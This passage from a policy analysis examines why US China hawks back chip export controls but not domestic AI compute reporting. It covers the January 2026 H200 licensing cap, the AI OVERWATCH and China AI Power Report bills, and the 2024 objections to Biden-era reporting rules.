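At 40% of maximum speed, the total is about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a little more than Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. The provider can't be sure from the bill that the customer trained a model, but classifiers like those Ansari describes would help it tell.

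Identifying the real customer is harder. A Chinese developer can rent through a shell company or a reseller and divide its work among providers that don't share records. A provider that checks only the name on the account will miss this. In its November rule, BIS asks about ownership and indirect access for that reason, and a domestic rule would need to include the same questions. The government could also combine reports from several providers to find a customer that kept each rental small, which no single provider can do.

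### Why hawks accept these duties

Hawks have been willing to burden American companies to keep compute from China. The November rule applies to data centres abroad even if American companies operate them. Crowell & Moring warned that the Remote Access Security Act could significantly disrupt cloud companies' compliance work. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls Balancing National Security and AI Innovation* argued that the act would probably limit AI development in the United States. The House still passed the bill by a huge margin, so dislike of regulation doesn't explain why the same members have not asked American developers to report their compute.

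A better explanation is that the duties direct suspicion at different parties. Location checks and customer checks are meant to catch foreign buyers trying to evade American law, and the American company only has to help find them. Requiring notice of a training run implies that the government should watch the American developer's own work.

Congress can also add export duties to a system that exporters know, because they already need permission to send advanced chips to many countries. A company that buys chips for a data centre in Texas needs no such permission, so a new federal reporting requirement may look like the start of a licensing system. Export duties are easier to defend now that supporters can point to recent indictments and to Megaspeed. They have no equally clear case in which notice of an American training run would have stopped a Chinese company from getting chips.

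Advocates who want hawks' votes could therefore start with reporting on foreign customers inside the United States. A bill could require American cloud providers to report when they rent more than 750 H100s to a company with Chinese owners, the threshold BIS already uses abroad. It could also require chip makers to report large domestic sales. Both requirements would fill gaps in the hawks' policy, but the government still wouldn't learn from them when an American developer plans to train its next frontier model on its own chips.

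## Using domestic data to set export policy

Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has been willing to license some chip sales to China, up to a limit based on how many of the same chips American customers have received. Supporters of compute reporting can therefore also argue to China hawks that officials need to know how many chips the United States has, how fully it uses them and how many more it needs in order to decide how many China may buy.

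A government needs data on domestic compute to run an export quota, but not to ban exports. Many hawks want a ban, so this argument for reporting may appeal more to officials who favour controlled sales.

### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales. BIS now considers applications to sell the H200, AMD's similar MI325X and weaker chips case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Two of the conditions that exporters must meet depend on facts about the American market.

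The rule's introduction caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to customers for U.S. use. The binding text applies the 50% to total processing performance rather than number of chips, and counts shipments from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. Because each product has its own cap, the two versions set the same limit unless the maker changes the product's performance.

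Exporters must also certify, with supporting data, that the sale won't delay any existing or new American order for any of their advanced chips or take up factory capacity needed to make chips for American users. The rule allows for "normal lead times", so if American customers normally wait nine months, a nine-month wait doesn't prevent a sale to China.

Suppose a chipmaker has shipped one million H200s to customers at home. The cap is then

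1,000,000 × 50% = 500,000 chips.

If the true count is 1 million chips and the chipmaker may sell China half the number it reports, the cap should be 500,000. A 20% overcount raises the reported number to 1.2 million and the cap to 600,000, while a 20% undercount lowers the cap to 400,000. Either error moves the cap by 100,000 chips, enough to reach the reporting threshold for computing clusters in BIS's 2024 proposal.

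The real numbers may be larger. Khawam put the export cap at nearly 900,000 chips as powerful as the H200, which implies that about 1.8 million were delivered in the United States. A 20% error in the domestic figure would move the cap by about 180,000 chips.

### Who counts the chips

The exporter supplies the domestic count and certifies it. An independent laboratory must test samples from every shipment, but only to confirm the chips' performance. BIS promised to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. It expected about 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. Such estimates are rough, but this one gives no reason to think BIS expected exporters to study American supply in detail.

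The count can be wrong even if the exporter is honest. Chipmakers sell many chips through server builders and may not know where the servers go. An American cloud company might take delivery in Texas and later move the chips to Malaysia, where they no longer serve American users. If a reseller buys 2,000 chips as a domestic customer and smuggles them to China, the exporter still counts them as American sales, which raises the legal cap by 1,000.

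An exporter also gains from overstating its domestic sales, because a higher count lets it sell more to China. The 2024 proposal would have done little to expose an inflated count, because reports on only the largest clusters would have given officials a minimum for the number of chips in the country. To show that a count is too high, officials need a maximum, which requires counting smaller buyers' chips too.

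A register of chip sales would be much better for this. If buyers confirmed what they received and reported any chips they moved abroad, BIS could compare their total with the exporter's. It could make a simpler comparison now by checking invoices and asking the largest buyers to confirm their deliveries. BIS presumably doesn't need a new law for that, since it can refuse a licence to an exporter that won't cooperate.

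The rule's best-known critics have worried more about the Chinese side of the sale. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found "significant verification challenges" in the certifications, according to Khawam, who notes that buyers can redirect chips after they reach China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that no policy that permits sales could both be enforced and protect national security, and he wants to ban all AI chip exports to China.

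### What the United States has, uses and lacks

The count that exporters supply under the January rule is already a narrow form of domestic reporting. It covers only products that someone wants to sell to China under the rule. It gives BIS no information about Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips, which the rule doesn't open to such sales, or about chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. A domestic shipment total also includes chips that have since broken or sit idle.

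A complete register of clusters would show what the country has, but officials would need Belfield's proposed usage reports to learn how fully owners use their chips. Neither source would show how many chips buyers want but can't get. A start-up that can't get the 5,000 chips it wants has no cluster to report, so officials would have to look for unmet demand in chipmakers' order books and cloud companies' waiting lists.

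Order books are also an imperfect measure of demand. During a shortage, a buyer may order the same quantity from two suppliers and cancel one order later, which makes demand look too high. Another buyer may hear that the wait is a year and never place an order, so the order book misses that demand. Officials could correct for some of this by surveying large buyers about their plans, but a bill that covered only training runs and clusters wouldn't provide that information.

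The GAIN AI Act, Jim Banks's bill to give American buyers the first chance to buy AI chips, would have made these questions more important. To enforce it, officials would have had to know whether any American buyer was still waiting for chips. But waiting buyers would have had a reason to come forward, so officials could have gotten much of this information directly from them. Compute reports might have helped officials catch a company that claimed unneeded chips to keep them from a Chinese competitor.

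Other hawks share Banks's aim. Brian Mast said he wanted American and allied companies to receive the "highest tech first", without having to compete with Chinese buyers, according to MeriTalk's *House Foreign Affairs Panel Plans to Soon Codify Trump AI Action Plan*. Mast was asking for priority for American buyers, not for data on how many chips they already have.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the best chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill, Eastland reported. Huang said he didn't know the bill's details.

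### A yearly report on China

Congress has shown more interest in counting China's compute than in counting America's. The China AI Power Report Act would require an annual assessment of China's AI chips, data centres and models. James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate, introduced it in November 2025 with Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, and Bill Huizenga. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 47–0 on 21 January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced a companion bill in the Senate in August.

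The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) would require the commerce and state secretaries to report within 180 days, then annually for three years. They would have to estimate how many AI chips China makes, how much compute its five most capable organisations have, where its data centres are, and what share of its compute comes from diverted American chips. They would also report the number of operations used to train the most important Chinese models.

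The bill requires a comparison with the United States and partner countries "where applicable", but it doesn't require American companies to supply data for it. The secretaries may consult industry, and they must use existing government work as far as possible. Officials would therefore have to assemble the American part of the comparison from whatever information was available.

| What the report would measure in China | Where an American figure could come from | Likely gap |
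|---|---|---|
| Chips produced in a year | Chipmakers' sales | How many stay in the United States |
| Compute held by the largest owners | Company statements and private estimates | Which chips they have and how they use them |
| Location and power of data centres | Permits, grid connections and satellite images | Smaller or shared sites |
| Operations used to train leading models | Developers' statements and outside estimates | Figures that developers keep secret |
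| Dangerous abilities of leading models | CAISI's tests | Developers without a testing agreement |

Company accounts are a poor source for chip counts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. It didn't disclose how much came from the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. If all of it did, Nvidia sold 96,000 chips at an average price of $25,000, or about 69,000 at $35,000. A count of chips in the United States calculated from revenue would have the same problem. Accounts may also assign a sale to the country where the customer has its headquarters, even if the chips run elsewhere.

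Even the number of chips that have left the United States is hard to establish. Financial Express cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter mainland China. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, more than six times Nvidia's reported quarterly sales. Nvidia may have counted some of the chips in other quarters or not yet counted them as sold, but the public figures don't show whether this explains the difference.

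Private estimates and chip sales are probably good enough for a broad comparison of American and Chinese compute. If the United States has several times as much compute as China, a 20% error in the American figure won't change which country is ahead. Estimates of Chinese production seem to vary by more than that. Khawam's comparison implies that Chinese factories would make about 450,000 advanced chips in 2026. A former congressman wrote in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Huawei alone shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year. The estimates may cover different chips, and many of Huawei's are weaker than an H200. Better data on American compute wouldn't resolve the difference.

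Private estimates are not accurate enough to set a volume cap. The rule allows sales of a product up to an exact share of its domestic shipments, so an outside estimate that is off by 20% would shift the cap by 20%, just as an equally inaccurate certificate would. To set the cap, officials need the chipmakers' own records and a way to check them.

In late April 2026, the House Appropriations Committee released a separate draft proposal that would have the State Department compare American and Chinese AI systems. According to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities* (2026), the department would use independent public benchmarks to assess China's progress towards AI that does research and improves itself. If it used the same benchmarks for American models, the comparison wouldn't require their developers to report training compute.

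### The reasons sponsors gave

No sponsor of these bills appears to have cited a lack of data on American compute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Power Report Act* (2025) justifies the report by saying that export controls must keep up with technology and China's progress, so Congress must stay informed about China's present and future abilities. It doesn't mention gaps in what officials know about American chips.

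Husted said his four-bill package with Warner would improve understanding of China's actions, The Siasat Daily reported. Warner spoke of stopping adversaries from exploiting American innovation. Connor Pfeiffer of FDD Action (2025), an outside supporter, similarly argued that policymakers "need to know where China's AI ecosystem is advancing" and should use that knowledge to write export controls.

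Lawmakers who criticised the January rule also focused on what China would gain. At a House hearing that month, Mast warned that China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). He objected to the sales themselves and did not ask how Commerce would check the domestic count.

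One item in the U.S. Senate text could still help advocates of reporting. The annual report would have to analyse China's efforts to avoid strategic surprise, including any rules that make AI developers disclose information or give models to the government. If Beijing gets more information from its developers than Washington does from its own, they could present reporting as a way to catch up. A hawk might answer that the United States shouldn't copy Chinese state control.

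### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2, with one member voting present, for Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act on the same day it backed the report on China. Mast said the bill would keep advanced chips away from "Chinese commie spies", according to Ripon Advance's *House Foreign Affairs Committee passes Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act*.

As Khawam describes the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence to sell chips more powerful than the H200 to China. For the H200 and similar existing chips, it would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a sale. Congress could pass a resolution to block the sale, but the president could veto it. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales under a similar law, and none has blocked a sale.

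The bill would also cancel existing licences for these chips and freeze new ones until after the administration sent Congress a strategy for keeping the American lead in AI. Officials would find it hard to write a good strategy without some measure of domestic compute, but the bill doesn't appear to give them a new source of data. It would let trusted American cloud companies send chips to many countries without certain licences, as long as the companies kept control of the chips.

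Domestic data could still be useful under this system, because members might want to know whether American companies were waiting for the same chips before voting on a sale of 100,000 H200s. The notice gives them a chance to ask, though many would oppose the sale regardless of the answer.

### The licensing records

On 19 November 2026 Mast released records of Commerce's decisions on chip sales to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, about 26%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The approved buyers included Tencent (150,000 chips) and Alibaba (75,000), which are both on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. More than 30% of the approved chips were for companies on that list, which McGuire called "astonishing", according to Outlook India's *US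 Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped them. Commerce defended the approvals by pointing to the security requirements in the January rule.

The domestic count matters because it limits how many chips exporters can ship. To ship all 879,868 chips in the records within the cap, exporters would have needed to deliver about 1.76 million of the same products to American customers. AMD had at least three approvals of about 75,000 chips each, for companies linked to ByteDance, Tencent and DiDi. To use all three in full, it would have needed to deliver about 450,000 MI325X chips in the United States before it applied. Press accounts of the release list Chinese buyers and quantities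 but don't appear to include the American deliveries that exporters certified.

Congress may be able to get those figures without a new law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires Commerce to share the information it collects for export control with the leaders of the relevant committees, from either party, when they request it. That information includes licence applications, according to the office of Congressman Gregory W. Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs. He and Elizabeth Warren have used the law to demand records about the chip sales. A committee leader could also use it to request each exporter's domestic count, and then ask BIS how it checked the number.

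### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Supporters of the chip bills have tried to pass them as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version by mid-October. In November, after the Nvidia scandal, members circulated revised chip provisions for the final text. Lau and colleagues reported that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, supported adding chip restrictions.

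Opponents wanted a defence bill without new chip export controls. One of them, a former congressman writing in Townhall, had voted in 1998 to put communications satellites under the export rules for weapons. He argued that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and that the chip controls could likewise push customers towards Huawei. His objection is about lost sales abroad, so it doesn't apply directly to a duty to report clusters at home.

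Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved including three bills on 3 December: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which restricts sales of chipmaking tools. According to Eastland, negotiators made few changes to them. They softened the MATCH Act to let toolmakers still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

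Accounts differ on how long the AI OVERWATCH Act would keep the best chips from China. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that the updated version would ban sales permanently, while Eastland reported a few days later that the ban would last at least 18 months. Either version would leave less room for an argument based on quotas. The January cap would matter only for H200-class chips, and only if Commerce resumed licensing them and Congress did not block the sales.

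None of the three bills, as Eastland describes them, would create a count of American compute, and her report doesn't list the China AI Power Report Act among the additions. In early December the negotiators had not released the final text. The White House could still lobby for changes, as it did against the GAIN AI Act in 2025.

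## The objection that reporting costs the United States its lead

Opponents of compute reporting argue that it would slow American developers and let China catch up. Republicans made most of this case in 2024, against President Biden's executive order and the reporting rule that the Commerce Department was drafting under it. The objection may help explain why the hawks' bills of 2026 would count China's chips but not America's.

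Critics of reporting tended to combine several claims. They said it would burden developers with paperwork, tempt them to keep their training runs small, expose their secrets to hackers, and lead to a licensing system. Many added that Biden had no legal power to require it. These claims need different evidence, and a well-written bill could deal with some of them but not others.

### The case opponents made in 2024

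On 2 February 2024, twenty state attorneys general wrote to Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary. Sean Reyes of Utah led the group, and all twenty were Republicans, according to Route Fifty's *States clash over what responsible AI looks like* (2024). Fox News quoted them as warning that federal supervision would discourage AI development and "further entrench large tech incumbents". They also suspected that the government wanted to find out who was building models so that it could "bend those AI models to the administration's liking", for example by having the models censor answers in the name of fighting disinformation.

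A House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on the order the next month. Its chair, the South Carolina Republican Nancy Mace, said the biggest security concern about AI was losing the lead to China. According to the transcript in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), she argued that making developers share critical data could scare off innovators or send them abroad. Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked what goods the order directed companies to produce. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, answered that they were "documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information."

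Three of the four witnesses criticised the order. The Democrats' witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, replied that clear rules would give companies certainty and help the country innovate. She pointed to 5G mobile networks, where she said the United States had held back and then had to catch up with China. Her argument works better for product standards than for reporting, because a company does not find out what it may sell by reporting a training run to the government.

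Much of the hearing was about other parts of the order. Chilson complained that it defined AI broadly enough to cover ordinary software. His written testimony, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), cited a former Microsoft executive's view that the definition probably included financial programs from the 1980s. That criticism may be fair, but the reporting duty applied only to very large models and clusters.

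### Paperwork

BIS estimated that its proposed rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total and affect at most 15 of them. If all 15 reported, the average would be

5,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 333 hours each,

or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. If only five companies crossed the thresholds and the total stayed the same, each would spend 1,000 hours.

Assume that the lawyers and engineers who prepare the reports cost $500 an hour. A company that spends 333 hours then pays about $167,000 a year. The smallest training run that would trigger a report, 10²⁶ operations, takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million, so a year of reporting adds

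167,000 ÷ 139,000,000 ≈ 0.12%.

BIS may have underestimated the cost of reporting. Its officials could keep sending an answer back until they considered it complete, and the estimate probably leaves out red-team tests, though leading developers already run many of these. If the true cost were ten times the estimate, reporting would still add only about 1.2% to the cost of the run, and less if that cost included staff, data and failed experiments.

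The critics did not offer a competing estimate. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, acknowledged that specific dollar amounts were "not readily available". She argued that the order's requirements might still be costly because companies would need specialised staff and might have to delay products. A delay could cost much more than filling in the forms. But BIS's rule would not have required companies to wait for approval, so a delay would arise only if a company chose to settle BIS's questions before going ahead.

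The attorneys general were right that a fixed amount of paperwork burdens a small company more than it burdens Google. A start-up that can spend $139 million on one training run can afford the paperwork, but it would become a larger share of the cost if the threshold stayed at 10²⁶ while computing became cheaper. If the same run cost $14 million, 333 hours of paperwork would add 1.2% to the cost, and many more companies would have to report. Congress could avoid this by having BIS raise the threshold regularly.

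The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* pointed out that informal groups of contributors often build open-source models, so it may be unclear who owns them or has to report. At this scale, however, some organisation has to pay for the chips, and a bill could require it to report. The bill could also drop the questions about protecting model weights when a developer plans to publish them.

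The center, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, did not oppose reporting itself and said the data would help the government understand the industry's capabilities and weaknesses. It wanted BIS to choose models by their performance instead of their compute. Performance would be a better guide to danger, but relying on it would give officials no notice before training.

### Staying below the threshold

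William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked at the hearing whether reporting would chill innovation. Chilson replied that companies would have to choose between growing past the threshold and limiting themselves "artificially" to avoid the rules. He gave no example, and there appears to be no public evidence that any developer has limited itself in this way.

That is weak evidence against him, because hardly anyone had a reason to avoid the threshold while Biden's order was in force. BIS thought virtually no model in use had reached 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order after less than 15 months. Avoidance would also be hard to recognise from outside. If the order had still been in force when OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, critics might have blamed the reporting threshold for the reduction.

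Reporting costs give a leading developer little reason to keep its training runs below the threshold. If it stopped at 10²⁶ operations, it would save perhaps $167,000 a year, but at the recent pace of growth its competitors would be using 16 times as much compute after two years. A developer that had planned a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations might well cut it by about 5% to avoid reporting, since the model would be almost as good. Officials would then get no report on a model they wanted to know about, but such a small cut would hardly affect the United States' lead.

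A company would have a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold if it expected reporting to lead to licensing, because officials might then delay or forbid its training runs. That risk would matter far more to the company than the cost of the paperwork.

Timmons also asked whether companies could move their development overseas. Chilson said they "absolutely could" and that some governments were already recruiting AI companies with promises of lighter regulation. Under BIS's proposal, an American company could not have avoided reporting just by moving its chips, because the proposal covered the foreign branches of American companies. It would have had to become a foreign company and do its training outside the United States.

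Under the export rules of November 2026, a company that moved its headquarters to Singapore to escape reporting would lose the licence exemption that American companies have for advanced chips there. This makes such a move less attractive.

Another witness, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, observed that the order did not apply in China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. The same is true of most American regulation. It matters for the race with China only if the American rule slows developers down, and the paperwork alone would not.

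### Leaks

Mace asked the witnesses whether they trusted the Commerce Department to keep developers' secrets from China, and reminded them that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. Thierer and Chilson said no, and Turner Lee said yes. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, answered that government and others needed to improve their cybersecurity. Mace also cited John Villasenor, a Brookings fellow, who had warned that the reports would amount to a "target list" for foreign spies and hackers.

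If Chinese spies learned from BIS's files how each developer protects its model weights, reporting could help cause the thefts it was meant to prevent. That would damage the American lead far more than 333 hours of paperwork would. This objection fits the hawks' own concerns best, because a member can accept it without disliking regulation.

The confidentiality rule in section 705 of the Defense Production Act only partly answers this objection. It restricts what officials may publish, but it doesn't prevent hacking. Congress can also release information. Brian Mast had a good reason to release BIS's records on chip sales to China in November 2026, but developers may now wonder whether a committee will publish their reports too.

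The damage from a leak would depend on what the file contained. Spies can already identify the leading developers and the largest data centres from public sources. The planned date of a training run would probably interest competitors more than spies. Descriptions of security systems would be much more dangerous, as would red-team results that describe unfixed weaknesses.

A bill could therefore leave the most sensitive details at developers' premises, as with an inventory of model weights. Officials would lose time in an emergency because they could not search across companies. They would also need enough staff with security clearances to visit the sites.

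Hawks already accept similar risks in other programmes. CAISI, which is in the same department as BIS, tests some models with weakened safeguards, and the NSA also tests models. Anyone who broke into their systems might learn as much as they would from BIS's files. But these programmes don't prove that the department can keep secrets, and each new file gives hackers another target. An advocate who wants to persuade hawks needs to say where the government would store the reports and who could open them.

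### The first step to licensing

Commerce officials denied from the start that they were building a licensing system. Saif Khan, a senior adviser at the department, told a House committee in December 2023 that its use of the Defense Production Act was "really just an information gathering exercise", Axios reported. The rule that BIS later proposed matched his description, since it gave officials no power to stop a training run.

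Critics were more worried about what reporting would lead to. Huddleston said the order signalled to innovators that the government expected them to ask permission first. Their fear had some basis, because Belfield's plan starts with notification and ends with government approval of training runs.

Later proposals differ. Maria Cantwell's framework asks for incident reports, and Trump's June 2026 order rules out a compulsory licence. In 2025 Josh Hawley, a China hawk, introduced one of the proposals closest to licensing with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

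The government has also moved towards licensing without requiring reports first. The Commerce Department apparently never finished its 2024 rule on reporting foreign cloud customers, and in November 2026 it moved directly to licensing large amounts of compute that Chinese companies use abroad. When the department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, companies had no federal duty to report training runs, so blocking reporting had not protected Anthropic from sudden restrictions.

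Opponents are right, though, that reporting would make a licensing system easier to set up. Officials would already have a legal definition of a large training run, a list of the companies, and staff who knew those companies. A later Congress would only have to add the power to refuse licenses. But if the original bill gave BIS no power to delay or forbid training, each further step would need its own vote.

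A time limit would also help. Mace complained in 2024 that the order's powers had "no logical sunset". If a reporting duty expired after five years, its supporters would have to show what officials had done with the information before Congress renewed it.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The attorneys general argued that the Defense Production Act lets the president order the production of military goods but not supervise a new technology, according to the Utah Attorney General. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who later wrote an AI bill, raised a similar objection with Raimondo at a hearing in June 2024. He said Congress had meant the act for securing munitions in wartime, and that the companies in question had nothing to do with the defence supply chain.

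Raimondo answered that "it's not tanks and missiles", but that modern defence depends on AI, chips, data centres, satellites and drones. This account of the exchange comes from an opponent, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). The foundation complained that she had identified no shortage for the government to remedy. In its formal comment on BIS's proposal that October, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called on the department to withdraw the rule.

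Obernolte described the act too narrowly. In a passage that Mehra quotes, the act refers to defence needs during "peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". This wording also weakens Chilson's argument that Biden could not use the act because there was no emergency.

The critics had a better argument about purpose. Section 705 lets the president demand information he needs to administer the act, or to study whether American industry can support national defence. Burchett asked whether anyone had used the act to extract information instead of encouraging production, and neither Thierer nor Chilson knew of an earlier case. Yet Chilson had noted in his written testimony that the government commonly uses section 705 to assess defence industries. He objected there that such studies help officials decide where to expand production, while Biden's order would not expand AI production.

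Some of BIS's questions meet that standard better than others. Counting the companies and clusters that could build advanced models looks like an ordinary industrial study, and so does asking about the security of models that the armed forces may buy. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon have much less to do with industrial capacity. A court might have allowed some questions and rejected others, but no court appears to have ruled on them before Trump revoked the order.

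Mehra thought the order would also be vulnerable under the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find that Congress gave the executive branch a power of great economic or political importance unless it clearly said so. She suggested that the cost to companies might be large enough to count. But at $500 an hour, BIS's estimate of the hours required comes to $2.5 million a year for the whole industry, which is weak evidence that the rule is economically major. Her political evidence was stronger, since legislators in 45 states had introduced 694 AI bills in 2024.

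Her paper also contains a concession that advocates could use. She expected courts to defer to Trump if he ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, as long as the order addressed specific threats and real defence needs. She opposed Biden's compute thresholds and thought his disclosure rules would slow American developers, but her legal argument does not rule out reporting that is mainly about Chinese theft.

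A statute would settle the question of authority, because Congress would impose the duty itself rather than rely on a broad reading of a 1950 law. Several critics said they wanted Congress to decide, and the attorneys general called for the administration to work with Congress. After a Senate forum in December 2023, Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who later sponsored a bill on chip smuggling, told reporters that "we'd like to do this with legislation", according to Axios. That doesn't commit him to any particular bill, but he can't object to one on the ground that the president bypassed Congress.

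Congress could also clarify the penalties. Timmons asked whether a chief executive or board members would go to jail if a company failed to report, and none of the witnesses could tell him. A bill could limit the punishment to fines on the company, which would be a small concession to critics who dislike the criminal penalties under the Defense Production Act.

A new law would also last longer. Rozman-Kendler (2024), in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler*, told a House subcommittee that the parts of the act her department used were "non-permanent", so Congress has to keep renewing them. According to Mehra, Congress let the act lapse in September 1990, and it was not in effect during the Gulf War.

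A statute would not settle the argument about speech. Mace asked whether developers should have to hand over test results that concern politics or religion, and Thierer worried that officials would use such information to pressure companies. Congress could address much of this concern by limiting the tests to weapons, hacking and loss of control, which would leave out little that the hawks value.

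### Why the cost argument failed against the chip bills

In 2026 the technology industry used a similar argument against export bills that hawks supported. As Congress began work on the annual defence bill, Liz O'Bagy, who leads AI policy at the trade group TechNet, warned that location checks under the Chip Security Act could raise costs for American companies and create privacy and security problems. She said cloud providers would struggle to verify remote users under the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act. She also argued that tight controls encourage China to develop its own chips. She wanted Congress to give BIS more money and expertise instead of "layering new mandates" on companies.

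These arguments did little to reduce hawks' support. The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act in January with only 22 votes against. Even if all 22 had come from Republicans, most of the party would still have backed it. By early December the other two bills were on course to be included in the defence bill.

The export measures are also much more expensive. Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China were $2.4 billion in a recent quarter. Banning them would cost the company almost a thousand times as much revenue in three months as the $2.5 million that reporting might cost the entire industry in a year. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue, but still far more than the cost of reporting. Hawks who accept the cost of export controls must have another reason for resisting reporting, or must expect reporting to lead to something costlier.

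As with the rules on smuggling and rented compute, hawks' support for a reporting duty most likely depends on whom it treats as a suspect. Google and Microsoft both rent out compute and train models, so hawks may be willing to regulate one part of a company's business and not another.

The harm the export bills do to China is also much easier to see. A member of Congress who votes to block a sale of 100,000 chips can tell voters exactly what China lost. A reporting duty takes nothing from China directly and helps only if officials use the information to prevent a theft, test a dangerous model or write a better export rule. The government has not published an example of using the 2024 survey for any of these purposes.

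Distrust of the Commerce Department fits the record less well. Hawks distrust it on sales to China, which is why the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block its decisions. But they would also give the department's Bureau of Industry and Security new powers over exported chips and rented compute. The attorneys general had a narrower fear, that officials would influence models' answers about politics. Knowing a chip's location would not let anyone do that. A reporting bill would avoid much of this distrust if it covered only training runs, clusters and security, but would revive it if it required every test result.

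Party loyalty explains some of the Republican opposition in 2024, but probably not all of it. Republicans were attacking President Biden's order in an election year, and the attorneys general who joined in were all Republicans. After January 2025, Republicans could have written their own reporting requirement, with the reports going to Trump's Commerce Department, but the chip bills they have promoted most since then don't include one.

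White House pressure may partly explain why Republican China hawks in Congress have not pushed for compulsory reporting. The Trump administration favours self-policing, so a Republican who proposed compulsory reporting would have risked a fight with the president. Hawks took that risk over chip sales because they saw a large and immediate gain for China. They had less reason to do so for reporting, whose benefits are smaller and harder to show. The pressure was therefore probably a secondary reason, and it would matter less if members saw reporting as a way to hurt China.

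Some people may soon switch sides on reporting, because any reports that the new Democratic Congress requires will go to a department that Trump runs. After the department's treatment of Anthropic in June, some Democrats may share Mace's doubts about giving it developers' secrets.

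## What security-minded legislators have backed at home

Since 2024, Republicans in Congress have sponsored several bills that would impose safety or security duties on American AI developers. Only one would have made companies report their computing clusters, and it died in January 2025, about two weeks after its sponsors introduced it. The Republican-backed bills of 2026 would mostly require reports of accidents, thefts and dangerous abilities. They use compute only to determine which companies must comply, if they use it at all.

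Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, cosponsored the 2024 bill. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who sits on the House China committee, wrote one of the 2026 bills and leads another with a Democrat.

### Reports on clusters and training

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an office in the Commerce Department to oversee chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks from the most capable models. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the bill on 19 December with Jerry Moran, the Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and Angus King, an independent from Maine. It would have required anyone who owned a data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips, to report its location and the owner's name. The Commerce Department's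 proposed rule used the same number.

The bill would have closed a gap in that rule by placing the duty on anyone who owned such a site, so the duty would not have lapsed a few years after the purchase while the machines kept running. But the bill did not require owners to report how much compute a site held, so a site with 100,000 chips and one with 400,000 could have looked the same on the government's list.

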